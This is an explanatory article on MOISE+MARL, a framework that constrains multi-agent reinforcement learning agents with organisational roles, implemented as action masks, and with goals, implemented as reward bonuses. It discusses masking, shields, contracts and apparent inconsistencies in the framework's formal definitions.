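# Organisational roles and goals in multi-agent reinforcement learning: control, convergence and performance

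## What it means to give learning agents an organisation

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which several programs, or agents, learn by trial and error while acting in the same environment. Researchers have applied it to traffic control, mobile networks, the management of local power grids and the defence of computer networks. The designer supplies a reward, a number that goes up when the team does its job well, rather than specifying what each agent should do. A training algorithm then adjusts the agents so that they collect more reward. The agents may learn to do the job very well in ways that nobody asked for.

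One proposed remedy is to give the agents an organisation, meaning an explicit description of the roles they play, the results they should bring about, and the rules connecting roles to results. Specialists in multi-agent systems developed formal languages for such descriptions around the turn of the century, for agents programmed by hand. *An Organizationally-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Explainability and Control in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Soulé, Jamont and colleagues, 2025) extends one of those languages, MOISE+, to agents that learn. The resulting framework, MOISE+MARL (MARL stands for multi-agent reinforcement learning), comes from a group at Université Grenoble Alpes and the French defence company Thales.

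### Several learners, one reward

Suppose three agents work in a restaurant kitchen. The setting comes from Overcooked-AI, a team cooking game that is one of the four test environments used by Soulé and colleagues. At every step, each agent receives an observation, which is the part of the kitchen it can perceive, and chooses an action, such as moving, chopping or picking up a plate. When a finished dish reaches a customer, all three agents receive the same reward, whichever of them carried the plate.

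An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it has observed. Early in training the policy is poor, often close to random. As the agent acts and receives rewards, the algorithm makes the actions that preceded good rewards more likely. The joint policy is the collection of all the agents' policies, and a team's success depends on the joint policy. For example, waiting beside the left-hand counter is useful for one agent only if another puts finished plates there.

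The standard mathematical model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Decentralised" means that each agent chooses its actions using only its own information, and "partially observable" means that no agent sees the whole situation. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the present actions. The model has seven components, ⟨S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, γ⟩. The subscript i stands for an agent, and a, used below, stands for the actions that the agents take together.

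| Symbol | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the environment | Every arrangement of agents, ingredients, pots and plates |
| Aᵢ | The actions open to agent i | Move, chop, pick up, put down, wait |
| T | Transition probabilities: T(s, a, s′) is the chance that actions a turn state s into state s′ | The chance that a pot on the stove is ready at the next step |
| R | The reward function: R(s, a, s′) is the number the whole team earns for that change of state | Points for a delivered dish |
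| Ωᵢ | The observations agent i can receive | The counters and pots within its view |
| O | Observation probabilities: O(s′, a, o) is the chance of observation o after actions a have led to state s′ | The chance that an agent notices a finished pot |
| γ | The discount factor, from 0 to 1, which sets how much later rewards count | The weight of a dish served at closing time beside one served now |

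Solving a Dec-POMDP means finding the joint policy with the highest expected cumulative reward over an episode, or one complete run. Soulé and colleagues also accept a joint policy that reaches a minimum reward chosen in advance, which is sensible because the best one is usually too hard to find. Suppose each of the three agents could receive only ten different observations and had six actions. Each agent would have 6¹⁰ policies, about 60 million, and the team would have 6³⁰ joint policies, roughly 2 × 10²³. Even a small simulated kitchen produces far more than ten observations. Computer scientists expect any method that guarantees the best joint policy to need, in the worst case, time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. Learning algorithms look for a good joint policy without guaranteeing that it is the best.

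An agent's current observation may also contain too little information for it to choose well. An empty counter looks the same whether a dish is nearly ready or nobody has started one. In the general theory, a policy can therefore depend on the agent's history, the sequence of its observations and actions so far. Soulé and colleagues write a policy more simply, as a function of the current observation, but they use histories to define roles and goals.

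Agents that learn at the same time face a difficulty that a lone learner in a fixed environment does not. To an agent that delivers dishes, the cook is part of the environment, much like the stove, except that the cook is learning too. Say the delivery agent has learned over thousands of episodes to wait by the left-hand counter, because plates appear there. The cook then finds that the right-hand counter is closer to the stove and switches. The delivery agent's learned behaviour no longer fits the kitchen, and while it relearns, its own changes alter which actions earn the cook reward. This problem, called non-stationarity, removes the usual guarantees of convergence, the point at which further training no longer changes behaviour or reward much.

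When a team does settle, its choice may be arbitrary, since either counter would have worked. Soulé and colleagues observe that trained agents sometimes develop stable, complementary specialisms that resemble roles, but they caution against assuming that every trained team has an organisation. Either way, the designer learns how the agents divide the work only after training.

### Groups and roles without goals

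An organisational model is a vocabulary for describing how agents divide and coordinate their work. *A MARL-based Approach for Easing MAS Organization Engineering* (Soulé, Jamont and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of using one. A designer can work from the top down, specifying the organisation the agents should have, or an observer can work from the bottom up, describing the organisation that running agents already show, even if no one intended it.

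Ferber, Gutknecht and Michel (2003), in *From Agents to Organizations*, argued for the top-down direction. In the older, agent-centred style, a programmer builds individual agents, lets any of them talk to any other, and observes how the whole system behaves. Following the computer scientist Nicholas Jennings, they object that the interactions are hard to predict and likely to produce unwanted behaviour. They were discussing hand-written agents, but the criticism applies at least as well to agents that learn their behaviour.

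Their own model is AGR, for agent, group and role. An agent is anything active that communicates, from an ant to a person. A group is a set of agents that share some characteristic, and two agents may communicate only if they belong to the same group. A role is an agent's position in a group, and an agent may have several roles. Constraints can connect roles, for instance by allowing only a researcher in a laboratory to become its director. An AGR model of the kitchen might put the chef and the assistant in a cooking group and the chef and the server in a service group. The assistant and the server could then coordinate only through the chef.

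Ferber and colleagues deliberately stop AGR there. They think a description of an organisation should cover what is expected of agents and leave out how they do it, along with their beliefs, intentions and goals. This lets agents of any design join, but it also excludes a requirement such as serving twenty dishes before closing. Soulé and colleagues prefer MOISE+ partly because they regard AGR as informal, which seems a little unfair, since AGR has axioms in first-order logic. Its lack of goals seems a stronger reason to prefer MOISE+.

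### The three parts of MOISE+

In *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations*, Hübner, Sichman and Boissier (2002) introduced MOISE+ because the organisational models of the time tended to cover either structure or plans. Agents given only a structure have to work out how to cooperate afresh each time, while agents given only plans have no guidance when no plan applies. The earlier MOISE (Model of Organisation for multI-agent SystEms) was a first attempt to join the two, but it lacked an explicit global plan and made structure and functioning depend heavily on each other. MOISE+ lets a designer specify the two almost independently and connect them afterwards. Hübner and colleagues illustrate it with a soccer team.

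The structural part contains roles, groups and links. A role is a set of constraints that an agent ought to follow once it joins a group in that role. A link lets the holder of one role know about, communicate with or have authority over the holder of another. Authority includes the two weaker relations, so a coach with authority over the players may also talk to them. The designer can set how many agents hold a role and which roles a single agent may combine. The soccer team, for example, has exactly one leader and one or two coaches.

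The functional part consists of goals, plans and missions. The overall goal is at the top of a tree, and plans break it down into smaller goals that the agents reach in sequence, in parallel, or by choosing one of several. To score, for example, the team gets the ball to midfield, then to the attacking end, then kicks it at the opponent's goal. A mission is a set of goals that an agent commits to as a whole. Order matters within a mission, so a midfielder whose mission includes winning the ball tries for it only once the ball has reached midfield.

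The deontic part links roles to missions through permissions and obligations. A permission, per(ρ, m, tc), allows an agent in role ρ to commit to mission m during the periods tc. An obligation, obl(ρ, m, tc), requires the agent to do so. Whatever is obligatory is also permitted. In the soccer team, the goalkeeper is permitted to start the scoring plan, and once it does, the backs, midfielders and attackers are obliged to join in. Because the parts are separate, a designer can replace the plans and keep the roles, adjusting only the permissions and obligations that link them.

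MOISE+ was meant for programmed agents that can consult their own organisation. In the Moise project, agents reason with the organisation's specifications and a software platform enforces them. For *An Investigation of the Advantages of Organization-Centered Multi-Agent Systems*, Jensen (2010) built two teams to play a version of the video game Bomberman. He wrote both in Jason, an interpreter for a logic-based agent language, and gave one of them a MOISE+ organisation. When an explorer on that team commits to the exploration mission, the software gives it one goal at a time, first to find an unexplored area and then to go there. Jensen wrote a plan for each goal and left their order to the organisation. He found that this made him think harder about what the system was for and generally made the code clearer, though wordier. The organised explorer was also slower than the other team's, because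 it had to wait for the software to give it its next goal.

Hübner and colleagues treat agents as autonomous and leave open whether and how an agent will follow the rules of its organisation. A programmer can settle this for a programmed agent, but a standard reinforcement learner cannot read an obligation. A written rule affects it only if the rule changes what the agent can observe, what it can do or what reward it receives. MOISE+MARL therefore turns roles into limits on actions and goals into additions to the reward. It carries over roles, missions with their goals, permissions and obligations. Soulé and colleagues treat the rest, including links, plans and the number of agents per role, as implicit in these. This is convenient, but it is not obvious how a coach's authority over a player would be preserved unless the designer writes it into both roles by hand.

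### The kitchen as an organisation

The organisational specification is the designer's written set of roles, goals, missions, permissions and obligations. For the kitchen, Soulé and colleagues define three roles: a chef, an assistant and a server. They describe the missions only for the team as a whole, as preparing and serving a certain number of dishes within a given time. Divided among the roles, for illustration, that work might look like this:

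| Role | Work of the role | Mission | Goals in the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chef | Cooks and assembles dishes | m_cook | The ingredients are cooked; the dish is on a plate |
| Assistant | Chops and supplies ingredients | m_supply | The ingredients are chopped; they are beside the stove |
| Server | Delivers dishes | m_serve | The dish is with the customer |

Each role must pursue its own mission at all times. For the chef, this obligation is written obl(chef, m_cook, Any), and the other two roles have equivalent ones. A designer who wanted help at busy hours could add a permission, per(assistant, m_serve, busy hours). The assistant could then deliver plates during those hours but would not have to. The designer would also need to add carrying plates to the assistant's role, or the permission would have no effect.

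### The designed policy space

A specification divides joint policies into those that satisfy it and those that do not. The designed policy space is the set of joint policies that satisfy the specification. If Π_joint is the set of all joint policies and σ the specification, it is

Π_σ = {π ∈ Π_joint : π satisfies σ}.

In the toy count above, with ten observations and six actions per agent, roles that left three actions for each observation would cut the number of joint policies from 6³⁰ to 3³⁰ (about 2 × 10¹⁴), roughly a billionth of the original number. Missions could rule out more. *Assisting Multi-Agent System Design with MOISE+ and MARL*, which extends the framework into a full design method, treats the task as a constrained optimisation problem of finding the joint policy that earns the most reward while respecting the roles and goals.

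An earlier version of this idea appears in the original MOISE+ paper, where Hübner and colleagues draw four overlapping sets of behaviour: everything possible in the environment (E), what the structure allows (S), what the plans cover (F), and what achieves the team's purpose (P). The structure is meant to bring the behaviours that remain possible closer to P, but it does not make them identical to P. Three agents that keep strictly to their kitchen roles but never finish a dish are inside S and outside P. A server that starts a second pot whenever the chef falls behind may help the team deliver more dishes, which puts the team inside P, but the server has left its role.

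The boundary can also go out of date. Hübner and colleagues warn that an organisation makes a system less flexible, and that the allowed behaviours may no longer suit its purpose after the environment changes. They propose reorganisation as the remedy. *Using the moise+ for a cooperative framework of multi-agent system's reorganisation* divides this process into monitoring, design, selection and implementation, and tests it on robot soccer players.

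### Control, speed and reward

Whether an organisation works depends on control, speed and final reward. Control means that the trained agents stay within the designed policy space. Speed is how long they take to converge, usually counted in training steps. Final reward is the number of dishes the kitchen serves once training is over.

Control, convergence and performance do not always improve together. A kitchen team might always keep to its roles yet serve fewer dishes than an unorganised team, because the server stands idle while the chef is overloaded. It might learn its routine in half the time but stop improving at a lower level. An unorganised team might earn the highest reward by having every agent do a bit of everything, but that is no use to a designer who needs to know that only the chef touches the stove. The abstract of Julien Soulé's doctoral thesis, which his laboratory published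 as LCIS (2025), *PhD Defence “On the Organisation of a Multi-Agent Cyberdefense System”*, describes a related split in cyberdefence research between symbolic methods, which favour control, and learning methods, which favour performance. The thesis proposes combining the two to overcome this split.

A fair comparison of final rewards uses only the task reward, which is the reward for the job itself without organisational bonuses or penalties. The goals in a specification add bonuses, so an organised team can collect a larger total reward without serving more dishes.

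## Roles as limits on the actions an agent may take

A reinforcement learner chooses from a fixed list of actions, and the most direct way to give it a role is to shorten the list. An action mask is a filter that removes actions before the agent chooses. Programmers of game-playing agents use masks to stop their agents wasting turns on moves that the game's rules forbid. MOISE+MARL uses the same device for moves that the environment allows but the role does not, such as a server chopping onions. (A role can also fine the agent for such moves, which changes the reward and leaves the list alone.)

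### The role action guide

The part of MOISE+MARL that produces the mask is the role action guide, which Soulé and colleagues write as

rag : H × Ω → P(A × ℝ).

H is the set of possible histories, Ω and A are the sets of observations and actions in the Dec-POMDP, and P means "all subsets of". The guide takes an agent's history and newest observation and returns a set of allowed actions, each with a constraint hardness from 0 to 1 that sets how strictly the limit applies. The hardness is 1, the strictest value, unless the designer chooses otherwise. The notation allows a different hardness for each action, but the training formula uses one value per step.

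For the kitchen's server, a single step of training runs as follows:

1. The environment sends the server a new observation, say that it is holding a plate beside a customer.
2. The software looks up the server's role and the guide that belongs to it.
3. The guide compares the history and the new observation with the designer's rules, and returns a set such as {put down} with hardness 1.
4. A random draw settles whether the limit applies at this step. At hardness 1 it always does.
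5. The server chooses from the actions that remain, and the environment carries out its choice.
6. The new observation and action join the history.

The masking happens in a wrapper, a layer of software between the environment and the learning algorithm. Soulé and colleagues built theirs for PettingZoo, a standard interface for multi-agent environments, so a designer can add roles to an existing environment without rewriting it.

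### A pattern for the server

The designer has to tell the guide which histories matter. There are too many to list, since 10 observations and 6 actions give 60¹⁰, or about 6 × 10¹⁷, possible histories of ten steps. Soulé and colleagues instead let the designer write a small program that inspects the history, or use a trajectory pattern, which works much like a search pattern for text. Each observation and action gets a readable label, and a pattern is a sequence of labels with a minimum and maximum number of repetitions. One sequence can be nested inside another.

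Suppose the server's observations have four labels. When its hands are empty, it may be beside a finished dish (finished_dish) or beside the plate rack (clean_plates). When it holds a plate, it may be on its way somewhere (carrying) or next to a customer (at_customer). Suppose also that it cannot perceive whether the plate has food on it. The designer wants it to serve a plate only if the plate came from the finished dishes. A pattern for the relevant histories is

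[finished_dish, pick_up, [carrying, move]⟨0,\*⟩]⟨1,\*⟩

The inner brackets cover any number of steps, including none, in which the server carries a plate and moves. The asterisk means that there is no upper limit. The outer ⟨1,\*⟩ requires the whole sequence to occur at least once. The server's rules might then be:

| History | New observation | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Any | finished_dish | pick_up |
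| Any | clean_plates | pick_up, move |
| Any | carrying | move, put_down |
| Matches the pattern | at_customer | put_down |
| Does not match | at_customer | move |

A server that picks up a finished dish, moves three times and reaches a customer has a history that matches, so it must put the plate down. If it had started at the plate rack, its latest observation would be the same, but its history would not match and it would have to move on. The guide therefore takes both the history and the observation as inputs.

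The pattern has a flaw that appears on the second trip. Soulé and colleagues treat such a pattern as matching every history that contains the sequence at least once. The server's history still contains its first delivery, so if the server next arrives with an empty plate, the pattern matches and the customer gets the empty plate. A small program that looks only at the steps since the last put_down would fix this. Training does not reveal such mistakes, because the algorithm can find a good policy under faulty rules as easily as under correct ones.

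### How a mask enters learning

MAPPO, the algorithm that Soulé and colleagues used for the kitchen, is a policy-gradient method. A neural network gives every action a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores z into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b).

The agent draws an action with these probabilities, and training then adjusts the scores in the direction that should raise the expected reward. To mask an action, the programmer replaces its score with a large negative number, such as −10⁸, before applying softmax. This makes the action's probability practically zero and raises the other probabilities so that the total is still 1.

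Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, work through a case with four actions that all start with the same score. Renamed for the server, who has just picked up a dish and received a reward of 1, their figures are:

| | Pick up | Move | Chop | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, no mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Direction of change in the score, no mask | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
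| Probability, chop masked | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Direction of change in the score, chop masked | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

The mask stops the original score for chopping from affecting what the server does, so the update does not change that score. Huang and Ontañón prove that the masked update is the correct policy gradient for the masked policy, so a designer can add a mask and the learning algorithm remains mathematically valid.

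The proof requires the programmer to use the masked probabilities both to draw the action and to calculate the update. If the programmer masks only the draw, the update follows the second row of the table, and the score for chopping falls although the server never had the chance to chop. Huang and Ontañón tried this in µRTS, a small strategy game in which their agents earned reward by harvesting resources. On the largest map, the half-masked agents needed 49% of the training run to reach the target score, against 18% for fully masked agents, and their policies changed far more abruptly from one update to the next. On the smallest map, however, the half-masked agents finished with a higher reward (59.6 against 40), having learned to cross the map for extra resources. Each setting had only four runs, so it is hard to know how much weight to give that result. Masking the update but not the draw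 is worse for control because the agent can take forbidden actions.

Q-learning methods need the mask in two places as well. They include Q-Mix, which Soulé and colleagues used for their simulated warehouse. Such a method estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, meaning the total reward to expect from taking that action and choosing well afterwards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate towards a target, which consists of the reward just received plus the value of the best next action. In Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, the rule with a mask is

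The update is Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ], where the maximum is over a′ ∈ S(s′) only.

Here r is the reward, s′ the next state, S(s′) the set of actions allowed in s′, α the learning rate and γ the discount factor. The agent also chooses its actions from the allowed set.

Kalweit and colleagues give an example of what happens when the mask covers the choice but not the target. An agent comes to a junction. The lower route is safe and gives a reward of 2. The upper route leads to a fork, where a forbidden path gives 3 and a permitted one gives 1. Without any mask, the agent takes the forbidden path and gets 3. If the mask covers only the choice, the algorithm still values the upper route at 3, so the agent goes that way and then has to take the permitted path for 1. If the mask covers the target too, the algorithm values the upper route at only 1, and the agent takes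 the lower route for 2. Likewise, a server whose mask covers only the choice might keep walking to the stove because cooking brings a high reward, even though its role forbids it to cook.

If the mask applied to the target but not to the choice of action, the agent would plan as if it will obey the rules later, but it could still break them now. At the fork, it would take the forbidden path. In Q-Mix, the target combines the best next actions of all the agents, so each agent's mask has to apply to its own part of the target. Soulé and colleagues describe the wrapper's masks but do not explain how each of their four algorithms uses them in its updates.

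Agents trained without a mask may learn to avoid an action even where it is valid, because they have tried it where it does not work. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) identifies this danger. For example, an agent that has to descend a staircase at the end of a corridor will first try "descend" many times in the corridor, where it does nothing. Training lowers the probability of descending there, and because the network uses the same parameters everywhere, the probability also drops at the staircase, which the agent has not yet reached. The paper proves that, for a simplified policy with n actions, the probability at the staircase is at most e⁻ᴷ/n, where K grows with each training step before the agent first reaches it. The proof assumes that the action is worse than some valid alternative wherever the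 agent has tried it. This is clearly true of descending where there is no staircase, but less clearly true of an action that only a role forbids, since a server who chops onions may well be helping the team.

An agent trained with a mask may never learn its role. When Huang and Ontañón removed the masks after training, average reward fell from 40 to between 17 and 34, depending on the map. On the three larger maps, the agents tried to command invalid units roughly 130 to 165 times per episode, in episodes of at most 200 steps. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026), a study of factory scheduling, points to part of the reason by showing that training lowers the score of an allowed action that turns out badly, but never directly corrects the score of a masked action.

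Zabounidis and colleagues add that training with masks does not push a network to learn features that separate states where an action is valid from states where it is not. They therefore also trained the network to predict which actions are valid. In one comparison, agents that relied on these predictions scored 43.2, against 43.9 with the true masks. Without a method like this, a designer who wants agents to keep to their roles once deployed has to keep the wrapper running.

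### A smaller search

The earlier toy count, with 10 observations and 6 actions per agent, covers policies that always give the same action for the same observation. A role that allows only 2 actions for each observation shrinks it as follows:

| Actions allowed per observation | Policies for one agent | Joint policies for two agents |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60,466,176 | 3,656,158,440,062,976 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

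The role cuts the number of policies available to one agent by a factor of 59,049, and giving both agents such a role cuts the number of joint policies by a factor of about 3.5 billion. If only one of the two agents has a role, roughly 62 billion joint policies remain, so the unrestricted agent accounts for most of the search.

These figures assume a hardness of 1 and a role that depends only on the newest observation. At any lower hardness, every policy remains possible and the role only makes some behaviour rarer.

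The figures are also a poor guide to training time, because learning algorithms do not try policies one by one. Kalweit and colleagues compared masked Q-learning with ordinary Q-learning that received an infinitely large penalty for entering an unsafe state. On small decision trees, the masked version needed 25% fewer samples when there was one tempting but unsafe branch, and up to 90% fewer when there were ten. These savings are useful but far smaller than a factor of billions. The count does not indicate whether the best policy is among the 1,024 that remain.

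### Constraint hardness

A hardness between 0 and 1 works as a probability. If an agent's unmasked policy would choose a forbidden action with probability f, then at hardness ch it does so with probability (1 − ch) × f. For example, a server that would leave its role on 20% of steps without the mask does so on 2% of steps at hardness 0.9. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one forbidden action over 100 steps is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Even at hardness 0.99, the chance is 18%. This may be acceptable for a preference about who chops the onions, but if only the chef may touch the stove, the designer needs a hardness of exactly 1.

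This account follows the prose of Soulé and colleagues, in which the agent must stay within its role whenever a random number, at least 0 and less than 1, is below the hardness. Their formal Definition 1 reverses the two cases, so the agent chooses from all actions when the number is below the hardness and from the role's actions otherwise. Under that definition, a hardness of 1, which is meant to be the strictest setting, would never enforce the role, and a hardness of 0 would always enforce it. The condition is the same in the preprint and the conference proceedings.

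The reported results match the paper's written description of hardness. In the kitchen, 7.1% of actions broke the roles' rules at hardness 0 and none did at hardness 1. In the warehouse, the rate fell from 7.8% to zero as hardness increased. Definition 1 implies the opposite trend, so its formula most likely contains an error. Anyone who programmed the framework from the formula alone would get agents that ignore their roles when the designer wants the most control.

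### Gaps and clashes in the rules

Even with full hardness, a role can fail because of how the designer wrote it. In the simplest case, no rule covers an observation, such as a broken plate on the floor, and the software needs a default. If the default allows every action, the role stops limiting the agent without anyone noticing, and if it allows none, the agent has no action to choose. Soulé and colleagues avoided the problem in their tests by writing rules that covered all observations, which they acknowledge as a possible bias. It is a fairly serious one for their cyberdefence environment, because real attackers try to create situations the defenders have not planned for.

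Rules that are sensible separately can also combine to leave an agent with no permitted action. One rule might forbid the server to block the aisle, while another forbids it to leave a customer who is ordering. If the customer is in the aisle, every action is forbidden. The usual way of masking then sets every score to −10⁸, so softmax gives all the forbidden actions the same probability. The agent picks one at random, and the program reports no error. In Q-learning, the algorithm would have to find the maximum of an empty set. A designer can reduce the risk by always allowing the agent to wait, provided that waiting is harmless.

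Roles that are safe individually can also conflict when agents act together. The chef and the server may both be allowed to step into the narrow gap by the counter, but they collide if they do so at the same time. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) reduces the problem to two agents that each choose 0 or 1. Every combination is safe except (1, 1), and (1, 0) gives the team the highest reward.

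If each agent's mask may allow only actions that are safe whatever the other agent does, both masks must forbid 1. That leaves only (0, 0), and the team loses its best option. Allowing 1 to both agents would permit the collision at (1, 1). No pair of separate masks can permit exactly the three safe combinations, because separate masks permit every combination of the actions they allow. However, if the second agent commits to always choosing 0, the first can safely choose either action, and the team can again choose (1, 0).

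MOISE+MARL has the same limitation because each role action guide depends on one agent's own history and observation. The agents in Definition 1 take turns, which helps a little because the server may observe that the chef has already stepped into the gap. When agents move simultaneously, or the server can't see the chef, the designer has to give one role the right of way in advance.

### Shields

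A shield is an action mask that a program derives from a formal safety condition and a model of the environment. Engineers write the condition in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "two agents are never in the same cell". The program starts with the set of situations that do not already break the condition. It repeatedly deletes any situation in which no choice of actions is certain to keep the agents in the set, until no such situation remains. The shield then permits only actions that keep the agents in the remaining set. Alshiekh and colleagues (2018), cited by Soulé and colleagues, designed their shields to forbid an action only when it could lead to a violation.

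Because of this calculation, a shield accounts for what an action could lead to, while a role action guide does not. Suppose the server's role allows it to enter a dead-end aisle where the chef may trap it, leaving it no action that follows the rules. The guide would let the server enter, then return an empty set once it was stuck. A shield would keep the server out of the aisle.

A shield's guarantee also holds for any policy, including an untrained one. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), Brorholt and colleagues contrast this with rewards that encourage safety but do not guarantee it. The shield's guarantee requires a model that includes everything that can really happen. Shields also only prevent what must never happen, so they cannot make a server deliver dishes. Soulé and colleagues rightly argue that MOISE+MARL goes further than shielding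 because it steers agents towards whole roles, but its role action guide comes without a safety proof.

The simplest shield for a team checks all the agents' actions together, which requires a central controller while the agents are running. Researchers have looked for ways to split this shield into one mask per agent. As Adalat and colleagues describe it, the method of Melcer and colleagues starts from one joint action known to be safe and adds actions to each agent's set only while every resulting combination stays safe. The method works without communication but discards some safe combinations, as in the two-agent example.

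Brorholt and colleagues let an agent rely on guarantees only from agents that come before it in a fixed order. This would suit a line of cars in which each depends on the car ahead, but it does not suit a chef and a server who depend on each other.

Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, focus on agents that perceive little. In one example, two agents on a small grid perceive nothing, so their observations never change and a mask based on the current observation cannot keep them apart. A shield that keeps track of the time step can keep them apart by moving them along a fixed sequence of safe positions. Each agent's shield keeps a list of the situations the team might be in and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. Sometimes there is no such action, which Yang and Yoshida call shield failure.

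They measured how often this happens when agents choose at random from the actions the shield permits. These are their results for three agents on a four-by-four grid with nine obstacles. The cautious shield uses one rule for all situations, and the permissive one uses a separate rule for each combination of observations.

| Shield | Viewing distance | Collision | Shield failure | All agents reach their targets |
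|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.9% | 0% | 3.1% |
| Cautious | 1 cell | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Permissive | 1 cell | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| Cautious | 2 cells | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Permissive | 2 cells | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

Both shields prevented every collision. The cautious shield did so largely by keeping agents where they were, and its teams reached their targets even less often than unshielded teams. Teams with the permissive shield reached their targets much more often, but when agents could see only one cell away, the shield had no safe action to offer in 41% of cases. A working system would still have to do something in those cases, so the absence of collisions is less reassuring than it looks. Increasing the viewing distance to two cells nearly solved the problem. This suggests that role designers may gain more from giving agents more information than from refining the rules.

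Adalat and colleagues use contracts to handle the problem of mutual dependence. A contract assigns each agent a promise, and each agent's mask may rely on the promises of the others. In Pressure Plate, one of their test environments, two agents stand on plates to hold doors open while a third runs through. Ordinary separate masks keep the runner away from the doors, because a door-holder might step off its plate. Under the contract, the holders promise to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner's mask can allow it to go through.

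These promises are in effect roles, and a designer could write them by hand in MOISE+MARL as limits on what a door-holder may do. Adalat and colleagues also use a program to check that the promises together imply the safety condition and that the agents can always keep them. The program checks all the promises at once, so the agents do not need a fixed order. The team then trains under different approved contracts and gradually favours those that yield more reward. It changes contract only between episodes, which preserves the guarantee.

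In three of the six test environments, the safety condition could not be split into ordinary separate masks. In the other three, teams with contracts earned more reward than teams with ordinary masks, and approached the reward of a shielded team under central control. The method can find only contracts in its library, and Adalat and colleagues limited their search to short formulas. They also found that agents sometimes learn better under a stricter contract than under the one that permits the most actions, because the stricter contract can make it easier for them to coordinate.

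## Goals and role penalties as changes to the reward

A mask cannot make the server deliver anything, so MOISE+MARL also changes the agents' rewards. This is called reward shaping, which adds bonuses or penalties to the task reward to guide learning.

### The two reward guides

The goal reward guide, grg : H → ℝ, returns a bonus, r_b, if an agent's history contains a sequence of observations and actions that the designer considers characteristic of the goal, and 0 otherwise. The designer describes the sequence with the same trajectory patterns or small programs that define roles. For the chef's goal "the dish is on a plate", the pattern might be [cooked_food, plate_up]⟨1,\*⟩. Soulé and colleagues call a goal a soft constraint because an agent that never reaches it only misses the bonus.

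The role reward guide, rrg : H × Ω × A → ℝ, takes the history, the newest observation and the agent's action. It returns a negative penalty r_m if the role action guide does not allow the action, and 0 otherwise. The designer can therefore write the role's rules once and use them for a mask, a penalty or both. At full hardness the mask prevents every breach, so the penalty matters only for roles below full hardness.

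### What one step is worth

Put together, the reward for a step at time t, in which agent i acts, is

R′ₜ = R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + Σₘ vₘ(t) · grgₘ(hₜ₊₁) / (1 − pₘ + ε) + (1 − chₜ) · rrgₜ.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) | The task reward |
| Σₘ | A sum over the missions that the agent's role may or must pursue |
| vₘ(t) | 1 during the periods when the permission or obligation applies, otherwise 0 |
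| grgₘ(hₜ₊₁) | The bonuses for the mission's goals, each multiplied by a weight w and then added up |
| pₘ | 1 if the mission is an obligation, 0 if it is a permission |
| ε | A small positive number that prevents division by zero |
| chₜ | The constraint hardness |
| rrgₜ | The role penalty, or 0 |

Suppose a delivered dish earns 20 points, and the server has an obligation to pursue a mission with one goal, "the dish is with the customer". The goal has a bonus of 2 and a weight of 1, and ε is 0.1. On the step when the server first delivers a dish, the task reward is 20, the goal adds 2 / 0.1 = 20, and there is no penalty, so the total reward is 40, twice the task reward alone.

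The fraction 1/(1 − p + ε) is the mission weight. With ε = 0.1 it is 10 for an obligation and about 0.91 for a permission. Other values of ε give quite different organisations:

| ε | Weight of an obligation | Weight of a permission | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 101 |

As ε shrinks, the obligation's weight grows without limit, while the permission's weight barely changes. Lowering ε to make obligations count for more than permissions also makes obligations count for more than the dishes, unless the designer reduces the bonuses to match.

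The weights also change what "permission" and "obligation" mean. In MOISE+, a permission only allows an action, but here an assistant with permission to serve at busy hours earns 0.91 of the bonus for doing so, which gives it a reason to serve. Fulfilling an obligation earns more of the bonus, but an agent that ignores it loses only the bonus. mma_wrapper's *Modules*, the documentation for the group's published Python code, lists permissions and obligations separately but gives neither a numerical weight. The only time constraint it defines is "ANY", so a designer would have to extend the code to limit the assistant's permission to busy hours.

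### Hardness and the size of the penalty

The formula multiplies the role penalty by one minus the hardness. In their prose, Soulé and colleagues instead describe a penalty weighted by the hardness itself. The difference is large for loosely enforced roles. Take the earlier server, which would leave its role on 20% of steps without a mask, and set the penalty at 10 points. Its average loss per step would be:

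| Hardness | Weight 1 − ch (formula) | Weight ch (prose) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Either version could be sensible. Under the formula, the penalty gradually replaces the mask as the mask loosens. Under the prose description, a role of hardness 0 has no effect, which is probably what most people would expect.

Definition 1 also reverses the mask, and a single slip would explain both reversals. If ch in the formula stands for softness, meaning one minus the hardness, the formula agrees with the prose on the mask and on the penalty. The kitchen results point the same way. At hardness 0, agents broke the rules exactly as often as agents trained with no organisation. A full penalty should have brought that down. (The two figures may come from the same runs, in which case they settle nothing.)

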